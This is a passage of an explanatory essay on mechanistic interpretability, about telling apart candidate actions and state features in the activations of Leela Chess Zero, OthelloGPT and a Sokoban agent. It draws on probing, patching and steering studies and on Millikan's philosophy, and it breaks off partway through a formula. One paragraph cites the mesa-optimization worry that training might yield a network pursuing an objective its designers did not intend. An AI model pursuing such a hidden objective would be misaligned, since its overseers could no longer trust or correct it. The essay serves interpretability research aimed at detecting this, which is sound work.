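# How to tell distinct candidate actions apart inside a neural network's activations

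## Background: how networks hold information, and why candidates are hard to count

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training process adjusts, rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Between input and output, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies activations to try to explain what a network does. Many networks select actions, such as a move in a game, a step through a maze or the next word of a sentence. Researchers do not yet know how often these networks represent several possible actions before selecting one, or how to tell those actions apart in the activations. A candidate is an action or plan that a system represents as one of several alternatives.

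The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a conventional search program, which tries out sequences of moves and stores them in a tree. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass. A bot that plays from those probabilities alone has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is a knight to g6. Black's pawn takes the knight, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network prefers the knight move, but that preference alone doesn't show whether it also represented another first move and rejected it.

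The network's last step fills a 64 by 64 grid with a score for every pair of source and target squares, blocks the illegal pairs, and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. Every legal move therefore gets a probability in every position, whether or not anything earlier in the network treated it as an option. If a rook move gets 3%, we have to examine the network's internal activations to find out whether it was treated as one.

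### Layers, positions and directions

Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer works on a row of positions, which are tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model and squares of the board in Leela. Leela's network has 15 layers, and after each one it holds a vector of 768 numbers for every square. The activations for one board after a single layer therefore come to 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers.

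The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. A layer has two parts: attention, which carries information from one position to another, and a small network (an MLP) that works on each position separately. Write h₀ for the vector that encodes the input on g6, and aₖ and mₖ for what attention and the MLP add there in layer k. After ten layers the vector on g6 is

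h₁₀ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₀ + m₁₀).

This description goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). It simplifies Leela, which also rescales the running vector itself as it goes. Even so, whatever layer 3 writes on g6 can still be there in layer 10, mixed with everything the other layers wrote, and the vector doesn't record which layer wrote which part.

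The activation is a vector of 768 numbers. Researchers usually work from the assumption that a feature, such as "a knight stands on this square", corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of 768 numbers. To measure how strongly the feature is present, one multiplies the activation by the pattern, number by number, and adds up the products. The whole activation is then roughly a sum of such patterns, each scaled by its own strength. A direction for "a knight stands here" would be a state feature because it describes the present situation, whereas a direction for "move the knight here", if one exists, would describe a possible action.

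Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis, and it holds only in part. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version has known counterexamples. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this kind has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the test data. This requirement is reasonable, and it also applies to claims about candidates.

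### Three instruments

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to extract one piece of information from activations. The training data is a set of activation vectors, for instance those on g6 from thousands of boards, each labeled with whether a knight stands there. Training finds a weight for each of the 768 numbers in a vector so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The researcher then measures how accurately the probe predicts the labels for boards outside the training set. High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

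A linear probe can have low accuracy even when the network holds the information, because the probe's labels may not match how the network represents it. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes that tried to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

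The opposite danger is that the probe learns the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. The standard check, called a control task, is to train the same probe on the same activations with random labels and see whether it does just as well. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives an example from six language models. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer had the right object colour among its ten best guesses 82–88% of the time, but it scored 88–99% on the control, so the first result doesn't show that the activations encode colour. Rejected chess moves are also hard to label, because a puzzle's solution gives the best move but there is no record of which moves the network rejected.

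Activation patching tests whether the output depends on a particular activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In the chess case, Jenner and colleagues start with a clean board, the original puzzle, and create a corrupted board by making a small change, such as adding a pawn, that spoils the winning move. They run the network on the corrupted board and save its activations. Then they run it on the clean board, replace the vector at one square in one layer with the saved one, let the later layers run as normal, and measure how much the winning move's probability falls. A large drop means that the output depended on information in the overwritten vector.

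They report the loss in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of the move. One set of patches in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average. Suppose the move starts at 50%. Its odds are 1, so its log odds are 0. After the patch the log odds are −1.88, so the odds are e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.153, and the probability is 0.153/1.153, or about 13%. The same fall takes a move from 90% to about 58%, and from 99% to about 94%. Log odds are a fairer measure than percentage points when moves start at different probabilities, because the odds shrink by the same factor each time.

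The copying can also run in the other direction, to test whether an activation is enough to produce a behaviour. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. If inserting an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run shifts the answer towards Paris, that activation was sufficient in that context. If the answer does not change, the activation may still have carried the information, because later parts of a network can compensate for an earlier change, as *Information Flow Routes* (2024) points out. *PatchLens* therefore goes too far in saying that an unchanged answer means the information lay elsewhere. Results also vary with the choice of contrasting input, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that they can vary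 with the measure and the method of corruption.

Patching can miss rejected moves because it detects only what differs between the two inputs. If the network represents a rejected rook move the same way on the clean and corrupted boards, the patch replaces that part of the vector with an identical copy, and replacing it has no effect.

Steering means adding, removing or rescaling a chosen direction in the activations and watching the output. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations over examples that show some behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not. The researcher then multiplies this difference by some strength and adds it to the activation during a new run. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the later layers respond to that direction, which is evidence of causal influence. However, Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector may disturb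 several features at once or work through a route the network does not normally use. Also, if a researcher adds a direction for a rook move and a chess network then plays that move, the network may never have represented the move before the researcher added it.

Steering is also unreliable. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) links its success to how cleanly the two groups of examples separate in the activations, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats failures as a sign that the concept may not be a single clean direction. Even a good probe doesn't identify which direction to steer in. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of language models' failures in medicine, two quite different sets of directions sorted the failures into three types with nearly equal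 accuracy, 51.2% and 51.5% (a random control got 34.6%), so accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer either set.

### Why the number of candidates matters

An influential definition in AI safety depends on whether a system contains several things to choose among. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They worried that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, with an objective different from the one its designers trained it on. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and added actions to the list of things a system might search through.

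Under this definition, a system can produce good results without being an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but does no searching itself, because its designer already searched for a design that works. Similarly, a chess network might contain a very large set of pattern-matching rules that together produce the right move without representing any alternatives.

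A network might also do something in between, working out one promising line of play several moves deep and then playing that line's first move. That would be look-ahead, but with only one line there would be nothing to search through. Jenner and colleagues present evidence of look-ahead along a single line and state that they did not test whether the network compares different lines.

So the definition requires at least two candidates, and the system must score them against an objective. The candidates need not all be present at once. A conventional program can search a hundred moves while storing only the move it is testing and the best one so far. A network could in principle do the same over successive layers, in which case a researcher who inspected only layer 10 would count too few candidates.

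### One array, no marked entries

Candidate moves are easy to count in a conventional chess program because it stores them in a list of known length, with each entry at an address where a programmer can look it up. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares studying a network to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the network's parameters as the program's code. *Mech Interp, Variables, Interpretable Bases*, a page of notes on the essay, gives a fuller set of parallels, in which activations correspond to the program's memory and a neuron or feature direction corresponds to a variable. Unlike an entry in the chess program's list, however, a direction has no address to look up until somebody finds it.

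Leela's activations are divided by square, with one vector for each. But a move has both a source and a target, and two pieces can often reach the same square, so both moves might leave traces in one vector. This raises the problem of binding, or how the network keeps track of which piece goes with which target. The vector itself has no internal boundaries. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the residual stream singles out the individual numbers, so one could rotate the whole coordinate system and leave the relevant computation intact. A single number, such as the 412th in the vector for g6, therefore need not mean anything by itself.

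Features are hard to count because the same vector can be split into them in more than one way. For example, (3, 4) could be two features, one of strength 3 along the direction (1, 0) and one of strength 4 along (0, 1), or a single feature of strength 5 along (0.6, 0.8). Both add up to the same vector, so the numbers alone can't determine which is right. How later layers respond to each direction could settle the question, but researchers have to intervene to find that out. A vector of 768 numbers can be split in far more ways, and the network may even store more features than the vector has numbers, which is known as superposition.

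Strength is also a matter of degree. If the direction for a rook move is present at a fiftieth of the strength of the direction for a knight move, researchers have to decide whether to count one candidate or two, because the activations contain no threshold.

Training a probe for every possible move and counting the successes would not show how many moves the network considers. The positions of the pieces determine whether a knight can reach g6, so a probe may well be able to read this from the activations even if the network never considers the move. In a position with thirty legal moves, the probes for all thirty might succeed, and the count would just be the number of legal moves.

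## What separates a candidate action from a feature of the current state

Probes for all thirty legal moves can succeed because the board position determines everything the network computes. Suppose the network evaluates the knight move to g6 in some positions but not in others. The position is the network's only input, so whether it evaluates the move is also a property of the position. A probe that reads this property from the activations sorts positions into two groups, and a sceptic can always say that it detects a state feature, namely that a knight on g6 looks promising.

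Conversely, a plain description of the board carries information about which moves are possible. A language model's activations are also a function of its input text. The model picks words partly at random, but the random draw comes after the network has computed the probabilities.

Comparing a probe with a baseline can show that a network has computed something, but not whether it is a candidate action or a feature of the current state. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposed measuring what a probe can extract from activations beyond what a baseline already provides. If the baseline is the whole board, the activations contain no further information in the strict sense, because the network computed them from the board, but the method can detect whether they make some of that information easier to extract. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement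 Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) made a comparable check on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. Linear probes predicted the agent's future pushes far better from its activations than from the raw grid, so the agent had worked something out. But a network can also work out a state feature that is hard to see on the board, such as a pin or a fork in chess.

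If a candidate action and a feature of the current state carry the same information, they must differ in what the network does with it. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopping list and an inventory of what somebody has already bought may contain identical words. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is for shopping and in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan calls the shopping list a directive representation and the inventory a descriptive one. When the words are the same, we can only tell which kind a list is by finding out how people use it. Similarly, to tell whether an activation represents a candidate action or a feature of the current state, we have to look at what the later layers do with it.

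### Five conditions

In a conventional chess program, the list of moves is clearly a list of candidates. The entry for the knight move to g6, for example, represents something the program can do. Playing that move rules out playing any other on the list. A programmer can delete the entry without changing the others. The search code reads the entry, scores it, and then keeps or discards it. The entry is on the list even when the program plays a different move. Each of these properties suggests a condition for calling part of an activation a candidate.

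The feature should represent an act that the system itself can take. Bush and colleagues labelled each square of the Sokoban grid with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or with "never" if it would not. These labels meet the condition because a different agent on the same grid could produce different ones. The label "a box stands here" does not, since it would be the same for any agent. A feature that represents somebody else's act also fails. In the chess puzzle from the previous section, the network must consider Black's pawn capturing the knight, but it cannot choose that capture for White.

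An action can count as "open" to the system even if it turns out to be impossible. A person looking for a chess move may consider one and then notice that it is illegal. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, the arrows that a probe decodes from the agent's activations first trace an appealing route, then a longer one, because the first was infeasible. It should be enough that the system performs actions of this kind and that its activations represent this one as available.

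Taking one candidate action should also rule out taking the others. Two first moves from the same chess position exclude each other, and so do pushing a box left and pushing the same box up. Successive pushes along one path do not, so a route of six pushes is one candidate rather than six. The actions must exclude each other, but their representations need not, because a network that compares two moves side by side must represent both at once. A probe that returns a single class for each square will therefore miss a candidate if the activations contain both "left" and "up" for that square.

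A researcher should be able to change one candidate action without changing the others. Features for individual pieces usually fail this test. In Othello, a player may place a disc only where it and another of their discs enclose a line of the opponent's discs. A single disc on the board can help make several moves legal, so editing its feature may change the legality of several moves at once.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, came closer to changing only one move. They studied OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts the next move from the previous moves. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns of three squares that would each make a move there legal, for instance one along a diagonal and one along a row. They found the neurons that respond to one pattern, set them to zero, and compared positions where that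 pattern made the move legal with control positions where only the other pattern did. For the 48 squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases with the targeted pattern and 8% of control cases.

So the neurons are partly separable, although in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. The experiment also reveals a problem with the condition. It separated two reasons why a single move was legal, so anyone who counted candidates by counting what can be changed separately might count that move twice.

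Later computation should treat the candidate as something to select or reject. The chess program's search does this, and the abandoned route in Sokoban suggests that a network can do it too. The condition is easy to weaken by accident, because networks like Leela end by turning scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose that one feature, of strength u, contributes to the knight move's score and another, of strength v, contributes to the rook move's:

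s(knight) = 2u, s(rook) = 2v.

Raising v lowers the knight move's probability, because the final step divides by a total. But it leaves s(knight) unchanged, so nothing before the final step has compared the two moves. If this final division counted as selection, every legal move in every position would be a candidate, and the word would not distinguish anything. If earlier layers compare the moves, changing v should usually change s(knight), so the lack of a change is evidence against a comparison. A change doesn't prove that the moves were compared, since two moves can be good for the same reason.

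Finally, the candidate should be able to occur without the act. Millikan reports a possible case from neuroscience. Jeannerod cited evidence that imagining and performing a movement partly involve the same dedicated brain area, and suggested that people keep from performing an imagined movement by inhibiting the normal connections to the motor pathways. If so, the same representation occurs with and without the act. A feature that appears only in a network's last layer, and only for the move that already has the highest score, would fail this test.

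This condition is hard to check with labels taken from behaviour. Bush and colleagues' labels record what the agent went on to do, so if a probe detects a push that the agent represented and then rejected, the detection counts as an error.

### Borderline cases

The following table applies the conditions to the chess program's entry and to four cases that are harder to classify.

| | Own act | Excludes rivals | Can change alone | Selected or rejected later | Present without the act |
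|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in a chess program's move list | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "This move is legal" in OthelloGPT | yes | only at the output | partly | no | yes |
| "This square is undefended" | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Forecast of the system's own next act | yes | yes | no, it has no rivals | no | only by mistake |
| Feature that only promotes one output word | yes | only at the output | often | no | yes |

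OthelloGPT receives only the sequence of moves, not the rules or the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced it, found that its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases after training on randomly generated games, 5.17% after training on championship games, and 93.29% without training. Singh and colleagues describe earlier studies as finding that the network first updates a representation of the board, then uses it to work out which moves are legal. Philosophers have mostly focused on the board representation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats it as evidence that a language model can have an internal model of an external state.

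*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) lists the set of legal next moves among the properties of the game state, alongside the board itself. This is correct under the rules of the game, because the discs on the board determine which moves are legal, regardless of any player's plans. But each legal move is also something the player could do, and the player makes only one of them, so a legality feature meets some of the conditions for a candidate action.

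OthelloGPT's legal-move predictions don't involve selecting a move, because the network learned from random games in which every legal move was equally likely to come next. The best possible prediction therefore gives each of K legal moves a probability of 1/K, or 10% each when there are ten. Training did not favor any legal move over another, so playing an actual game requires a random draw outside the network to pick the move. Training on championship games does favor some moves, because good players do, so a finding about the random-play version needs a separate test before anyone applies it to a network trained that way.

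Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what networks trained on Othello games had learned by training them further on small artificial tasks. Each task assigned an arbitrary label of 0 or 1 to each state of the game. A network that organises its inputs by the state of the board should give two move sequences the same label if they lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. The networks did this only weakly. Their generalisations followed the set of legal next moves more than the full board, which might seem to support calling the legal moves candidates.

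This suggests that the set of legal moves plays a larger part in these networks than one would expect from a probe for the board. But it does not make the moves candidates, because a network that computes the legal moves and passes the whole set to its output has not chosen among them.

It also matters when the probe reads the activations. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, replaced single moves in Othello games with illegal ones and trained a linear probe on the activations at the replaced move. The probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. But the move is already in the network's input by then, so the probe detects whether the last move broke the rules, not whether a future move is available. Cao and colleagues also leave causal influence to later work.

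"This square is undefended" is an example of what the psychologist James J. Gibson called an affordance, an opportunity for action that an animal perceives in its surroundings. Millikan counts the representation of a possibility for action as directive because it serves its purpose only when the animal acts on it. This reasoning gives a usable test in chess, which is whether a feature is useful only when a player makes a particular move. If g6 is undefended, White may want to put a knight there, Black may want to defend it, and the value of a different move may change. The feature can therefore be useful even when nobody moves to g6, so it should count as a description. "The knight can safely land on g6" is closer to a candidate action because it specifies one act, but it may still be only a fact that the network uses to score that move.

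A feature that predicts a network's next action may describe that action or help bring it about. Suppose a feature in layer 5 reliably matches the move the network goes on to play, and a researcher changes it from the knight move to the rook move. If the network still plays the knight, the feature was only a description, and the change has made it false. If the network plays the rook, the choice of move depends on the feature. Millikan suggests that human intentions both describe and guide action. Someone who intends to go out this evening is guided by that intention and can also plan around it, and it would be wasteful for the brain to store the same content twice.

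A feature that stands for a single act that is already settled is a prediction or a commitment, not an alternative. A forecast that changes between layers is harder to classify. Suppose a chess network represents a knight move at layer 5 and a rook move at layer 10. The network might have evaluated the knight move as a candidate and rejected it, or the knight move might have been a rough first estimate that later processing improved. Distinguishing the two requires finding out whether anything between those layers evaluated the knight move specifically.

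A language model acts by writing words, and many directions near the output only make one word more likely. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to distinguish such a direction from a plan. It defines forward planning as creating activations at an earlier position that encode something about a later goal word, and backward planning as using those activations to produce the words in between. Suppose a model is going to answer a question with "elephant". A feature that promotes that word only at the position where it is due has no effect on the article before it, whereas a planning feature should also make "an" more likely than "a". This is a good test of whether the model has a goal, but a feature such as "rabbit" in a rhyming poem counts as a candidate action only if there is also a rival word.

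### Features that describe and direct at once

A feature may both describe the situation and point towards an act. Millikan argues that the simplest representations do both, and names them pushmi-pullyu representations after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her main example is a hen's food call. The call is directive because it makes the chicks come, and descriptive because it works properly only if there is food where the hen is calling. The chicks go where the call comes from without first forming a belief about food, recalling that they want to eat, and drawing a conclusion.

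The neurons that Singh and colleagues found in OthelloGPT are similar. One fires when the discs on a certain diagonal make a move to H3 legal, and its activity raises the probability of H3. It both tracks the board and promotes the move, with no separate step that combines a fact with a goal. A chess network that consisted entirely of pattern-matching rules, as the previous section imagined, might contain little besides such features. Whether each one was about the position or about a move would then have no good answer. On Millikan's view, these representations are more primitive than descriptions or instructions, so they are not a combination of the two.

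Unlike the hen's call, a candidate action seems to require the system to represent an act separately from the push towards performing it, so that a later step can decide whether to perform it. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* distinguishes descriptive from directive signs by the functions of their producer and consumer. The producer of a descriptive sign has the function of making the sign match the world, so that the consumer can do its own task, while the consumer of a directive sign has the function of making the world match the sign. In a neural network, the earlier layers are the producer and the later layers are the consumer. Neither description quite fits a candidate, because the later layers often do their job well by making sure that the act does not happen.

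Millikan would probably still call candidates directive. In her theory, a function belongs to a type of thing, and most instances of the type may never fulfil it. Protecting the eye is the function of the eyeblink reflex, even if most blinks keep nothing out. Similarly, a candidate's function could be to bring about the move, even if the network nearly always rejects it, provided that training kept this type of representation because the network sometimes plays the move. This is a reasonable extension of her account, but it is too broad to pick out candidates, because in a network that outputs only moves, training keeps any feature only for its effect on moves.

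### What it would mean to misrepresent a candidate

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers criteria closer to laboratory practice. She divides a network into an upstream part, which computes an activation from the input, and a downstream part, which computes the output from that activation. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She describes these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

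Harding ties each criterion to a test. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information. To test for use, a researcher removes the information while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the information and checks whether the output improves. In one of her invented examples, a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting the activations to represent a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

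Examining the board can't tell us whether the network is evaluating the knight move, because that depends on the network, unlike whether "waltzes" is a noun in this sentence. Harding's criteria therefore fit the claims that come with a candidate better than the candidate itself.

A network can be wrong about whether a candidate action is available. OthelloGPT sometimes is. When Cao and colleagues had it generate 1000 games, 115 contained at least one illegal move. A network can also be wrong about what will follow from an action, as when it represents a rook move as checkmate although the black king can escape. In both cases a researcher could in principle correct the mistake and see whether play improved. But the correction would apply to a description of the situation or the future that is attached to the candidate, not to the candidate itself.

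A system can represent a candidate action and never perform it without misrepresenting anything. Similarly, if a shopper considers an item but doesn't buy it, neither the shopping list nor the bag is wrong. The system can also consider a bad move without misrepresenting anything, and if it chooses that move, the mistake is in its evaluation.

A system would most clearly misrepresent the candidate itself if it evaluated one act and performed another. For example, a bug could make a chess program score the twelfth move on its list and then play the thirteenth. A network could make the same error if its later layers evaluated moving a bishop to g6 and its output then moved a knight there. This would be a failure of binding, and correcting it should make the move match the evaluation. Such a case would be good evidence that the network represents candidate actions, because the error is hard to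 describe without distinguishing the act evaluated from the act performed.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects her third, misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves and that a diagnostic test for representation need not mention error. If this is right, it would not count against the claim that a network represents candidate actions if most of the errors associated with them turned out to be errors about something else. The criterion is still worth keeping in practice, because a claim about candidates is easier to test if it also predicts particular mistakes.

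### Whether there is a further fact

On a deflationary view, "candidate" is only a convenient description, and if two descriptions predict a network's behaviour equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct. The best argument for this view is that researchers already have a complete account of any network they can run, because they know every weight and can calculate every activation. Talk of candidates adds no new cause to this account and at most summarizes part of it.

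A small example makes the view plausible. Suppose that a network gives the rook move a fixed score of 1 and the knight move a score of

s(knight) = 3 − 5d,

where d is 1 if a pawn guards g6 and 0 if not. Without the pawn, the knight move wins by 3 to 1. With it, the knight move's score is −2 and the rook move wins. We could describe the network as proposing the knight move and rejecting it when a pawn guards the square. We could also describe it as computing a state feature, "g6 is a safe square for the knight", and scoring the move accordingly. If a researcher changes d, or replaces the 3 by some other number, both descriptions lead to the same prediction. It is hard to see what else could make one of them true and the other false.

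Real networks allow even more rival descriptions, because researchers can divide the same vector into features in many ways. Vafa and colleagues point out that if several accounts of the state can be read from a network's activations, ordinary probes cannot show which one the network uses. Harding leaves open a more radical possibility, which she calls an error theory. On this theory, models merely seem to represent properties, and the only good explanations are about the numbers or about the relation between inputs and outputs.

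Describing moves as candidate actions and describing them as features of the current state lead to different predictions when a network is more complicated. Suppose a network stores each move in a separate place and applies one shared evaluation to whatever it finds there. If a researcher copies the rook move's entry into the knight move's place, the network should now produce the rook move's evaluation there. There would be no reason to expect this if the network had a separate scoring rule for every move. The candidate description therefore predicts the results of experiments that nobody has yet run. It is also shorter, since with thirty moves it replaces thirty unrelated rules with thirty entries and one procedure.

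A deflationist can accept all of this and add that being a candidate consists only in supporting such predictions. That seems right, and it does little harm to the research, because the experiments are the same either way. But it means some questions about candidates may have no answer. One of these is probably whether OthelloGPT lists the legal moves or represents K equally rated candidates. Since it never has to rank one move above another, no obvious experiment would favour either description.

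## Candidate moves stored on chessboard squares

Unlike OthelloGPT, Leela Chess Zero has to rank legal moves by how good they are. It learned to match the results of an earlier network combined with a search program, which examined promising moves far more often than poor ones. Leela also has one vector per square, and a source square and a target square are enough to identify almost any move. If Leela stored information about a move on that move's own squares, researchers would know where to look for each candidate.

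### How the network scores a move

Leela's layers are numbered from 0 to 14. After the last one, the network turns the vector on each square into two new vectors. One describes the square as a place to move from, and the other describes it as a place to move to. Write aᵢ for the "from" vector of square i and bⱼ for the "to" vector of square j. The score for a move from i to j is

s(i→j) = aᵢ · bⱼ,

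which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. (Pawn promotion needs some extra machinery.) Every move therefore has an address at the output. The score for a rook move from d4 to h4 is always the entry for the pair (d4, h4), whatever the position.

The 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores come from only 128 vectors, so they are not independent. Changing the "to" vector of h4 affects the scores of all moves that end on h4, and changing the "from" vector of d4 affects the scores of all moves by the piece on d4.

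The architecture doesn't require the middle layers to store information about a move on the move's own squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head can carry information from any square to any other. Leela also has an unusual module, called smolgen, that lets the whole board influence where the heads read from. The network could therefore evaluate a rook move in the vector of some empty corner square, as long as later layers bring the result to d4 and h4 in time. It is still reasonable to expect the network to use the move's own squares, because each layer adds to what is already on a square, so information tends to stay where it is, and because the network has to compute the final score from those squares. Jenner and colleagues hypothesized that the network stores information about future moves on those moves' own squares. They call this a guess, which they then tested.

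### Evidence for a single line of play

They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves and a much smaller network does not. Each puzzle has one winning first move and one clearly best reply. They count moves by both players, so in the puzzle with the knight on g6, the first move is the knight's, the second is Black's capture on that square, and the third is the rook's move to h4.

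They patched one square at a time from a corrupted board. In the early layers, the largest effect came from the square where the two boards differ, and in the last layers it came from the first move's target square. In the middle layers, the third move's target square stood out. Patching this square in layer 10 caused the average drop of 1.88 in log odds mentioned earlier. The largest drop from any of the remaining squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55. So in the example, the choice of the knight move depends heavily on the vector for h4, although the rook has not moved there yet.

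Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head, L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12), that seems to carry this information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. An attention head assigns a weight to each pair of squares, which determines how much one square's vector receives from the other's. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights was the one for carrying information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to below 20%.

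Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except back to the rook's source square. They did the same for knight and bishop moves. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for the wrong piece type had little effect. This suggests that the network uses h4 to work out what a rook there would do.

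Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move will land by comparing the vector on the first move's target square with the vector on every other square. The probe was right in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

These results are good evidence that Leela represents a future move of the line it is about to play. They cannot show whether it also represents other lines, because the researchers chose puzzles with a single best line. The correct move is always Leela's top choice, and they chose each corrupted board to spoil that move. The comparison with other squares could also hide a rejected alternative. If a square held information favoring a rival first move, removing that information should leave the correct move's log odds unchanged or raise them. A rise counts as a negative reduction, so that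 square would almost never have the largest reduction in a puzzle.

### Two lines in the same position

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, searched 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles for positions where Leela is split between two first moves, giving each a probability of at least 30%. These moves begin two lines, A and B. In each line, Leela also had to give one reply a probability of at least 70%, and then one follow-up at least 70%. One of the lines had to be the puzzle's official solution. Cruz excluded puzzles that a weaker network finds easy and those whose solutions end in checkmate, which Leela seems to process differently.

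The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares, labelled here 1A, 3A, 1B and 3B. If two of these squares were the same, a patch on the shared square would affect both lines. Only 609 puzzles met all the conditions, and the two first moves still had noticeably different probabilities in half to two thirds of them. Cruz presents patching results for four patterns of squares, which contain 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

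Cruz required each corrupted board to keep both first moves legal but make Leela much less likely to play either, because a change that spoiled only line A would treat the two lines differently from the start. Cruz then patched one square at a time from the corrupted board into the original and measured the log odds of each first move.

Patching 1B consistently made A's first move more likely, and patching 1A did the same for B's. This was expected, because the network computes B's score partly from the vector on 1B. Patching 3B often made A's first move more likely too, and patching 3A often did the same for B's. The piece that would land on 3B gets there only on the third move, and only if Leela plays B. So information relevant to B's continuation seems to affect the current choice, even though A is a serious alternative. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, which Cruz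 attributes largely to the split in probability.

Cruz also set individual weights in L12H12 to zero. This head responds most when the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, as in the g6 puzzle. When both lines had this form, the head carried information from 3A to 1A and from 3B to 1B, with no significant flow between the lines. It also favored the official solution's squares in puzzles where Leela preferred the other move. If these results hold up, the network processes two lines in parallel, and one of them can be a line it does not play.

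L12H12 did not keep the lines separate in some positions that Cruz composed by hand, where two different first moves each led to checkmate. The Lichess puzzles contained no positions of the required form. L12H12 connected each third-move square to its own first-move square, from g8 to f7 and from c8 to d7, but also to the first-move square of the other line. Cruz suggests that this may reflect a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. It could also be a failure of binding, since a mate on g8 is no reason to make the first move of the line that mates on c8. Leela chose neither mating line in the first of the hand-composed positions, so they are probably unrepresentative of its normal behaviour.

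### Whether patching reveals a second candidate

As in the previous section's example with a knight and a rook, A's probability can rise simply because B's score falls. Suppose that A and B each start at 48% and all other moves share 4%. A patch lowers B's score by 1 and changes no other score. B's weight falls from 0.48 to 0.48/e ≈ 0.177, so the odds of A go from

0.48 / (0.48 + 0.04) ≈ 0.92  to  0.48 / (0.177 + 0.04) ≈ 2.22.

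A's probability rises from 48% to about 69%, an increase of 0.88 in log odds, even though the network's evaluation of A hasn't changed. Cruz's results are in log odds, so we can't use them to tell this effect apart from an interaction between the lines inside the network.

A better measure would compare A with some third move C. The last step of the network makes

ln(p(A) / p(C)) = s(A) − s(C),

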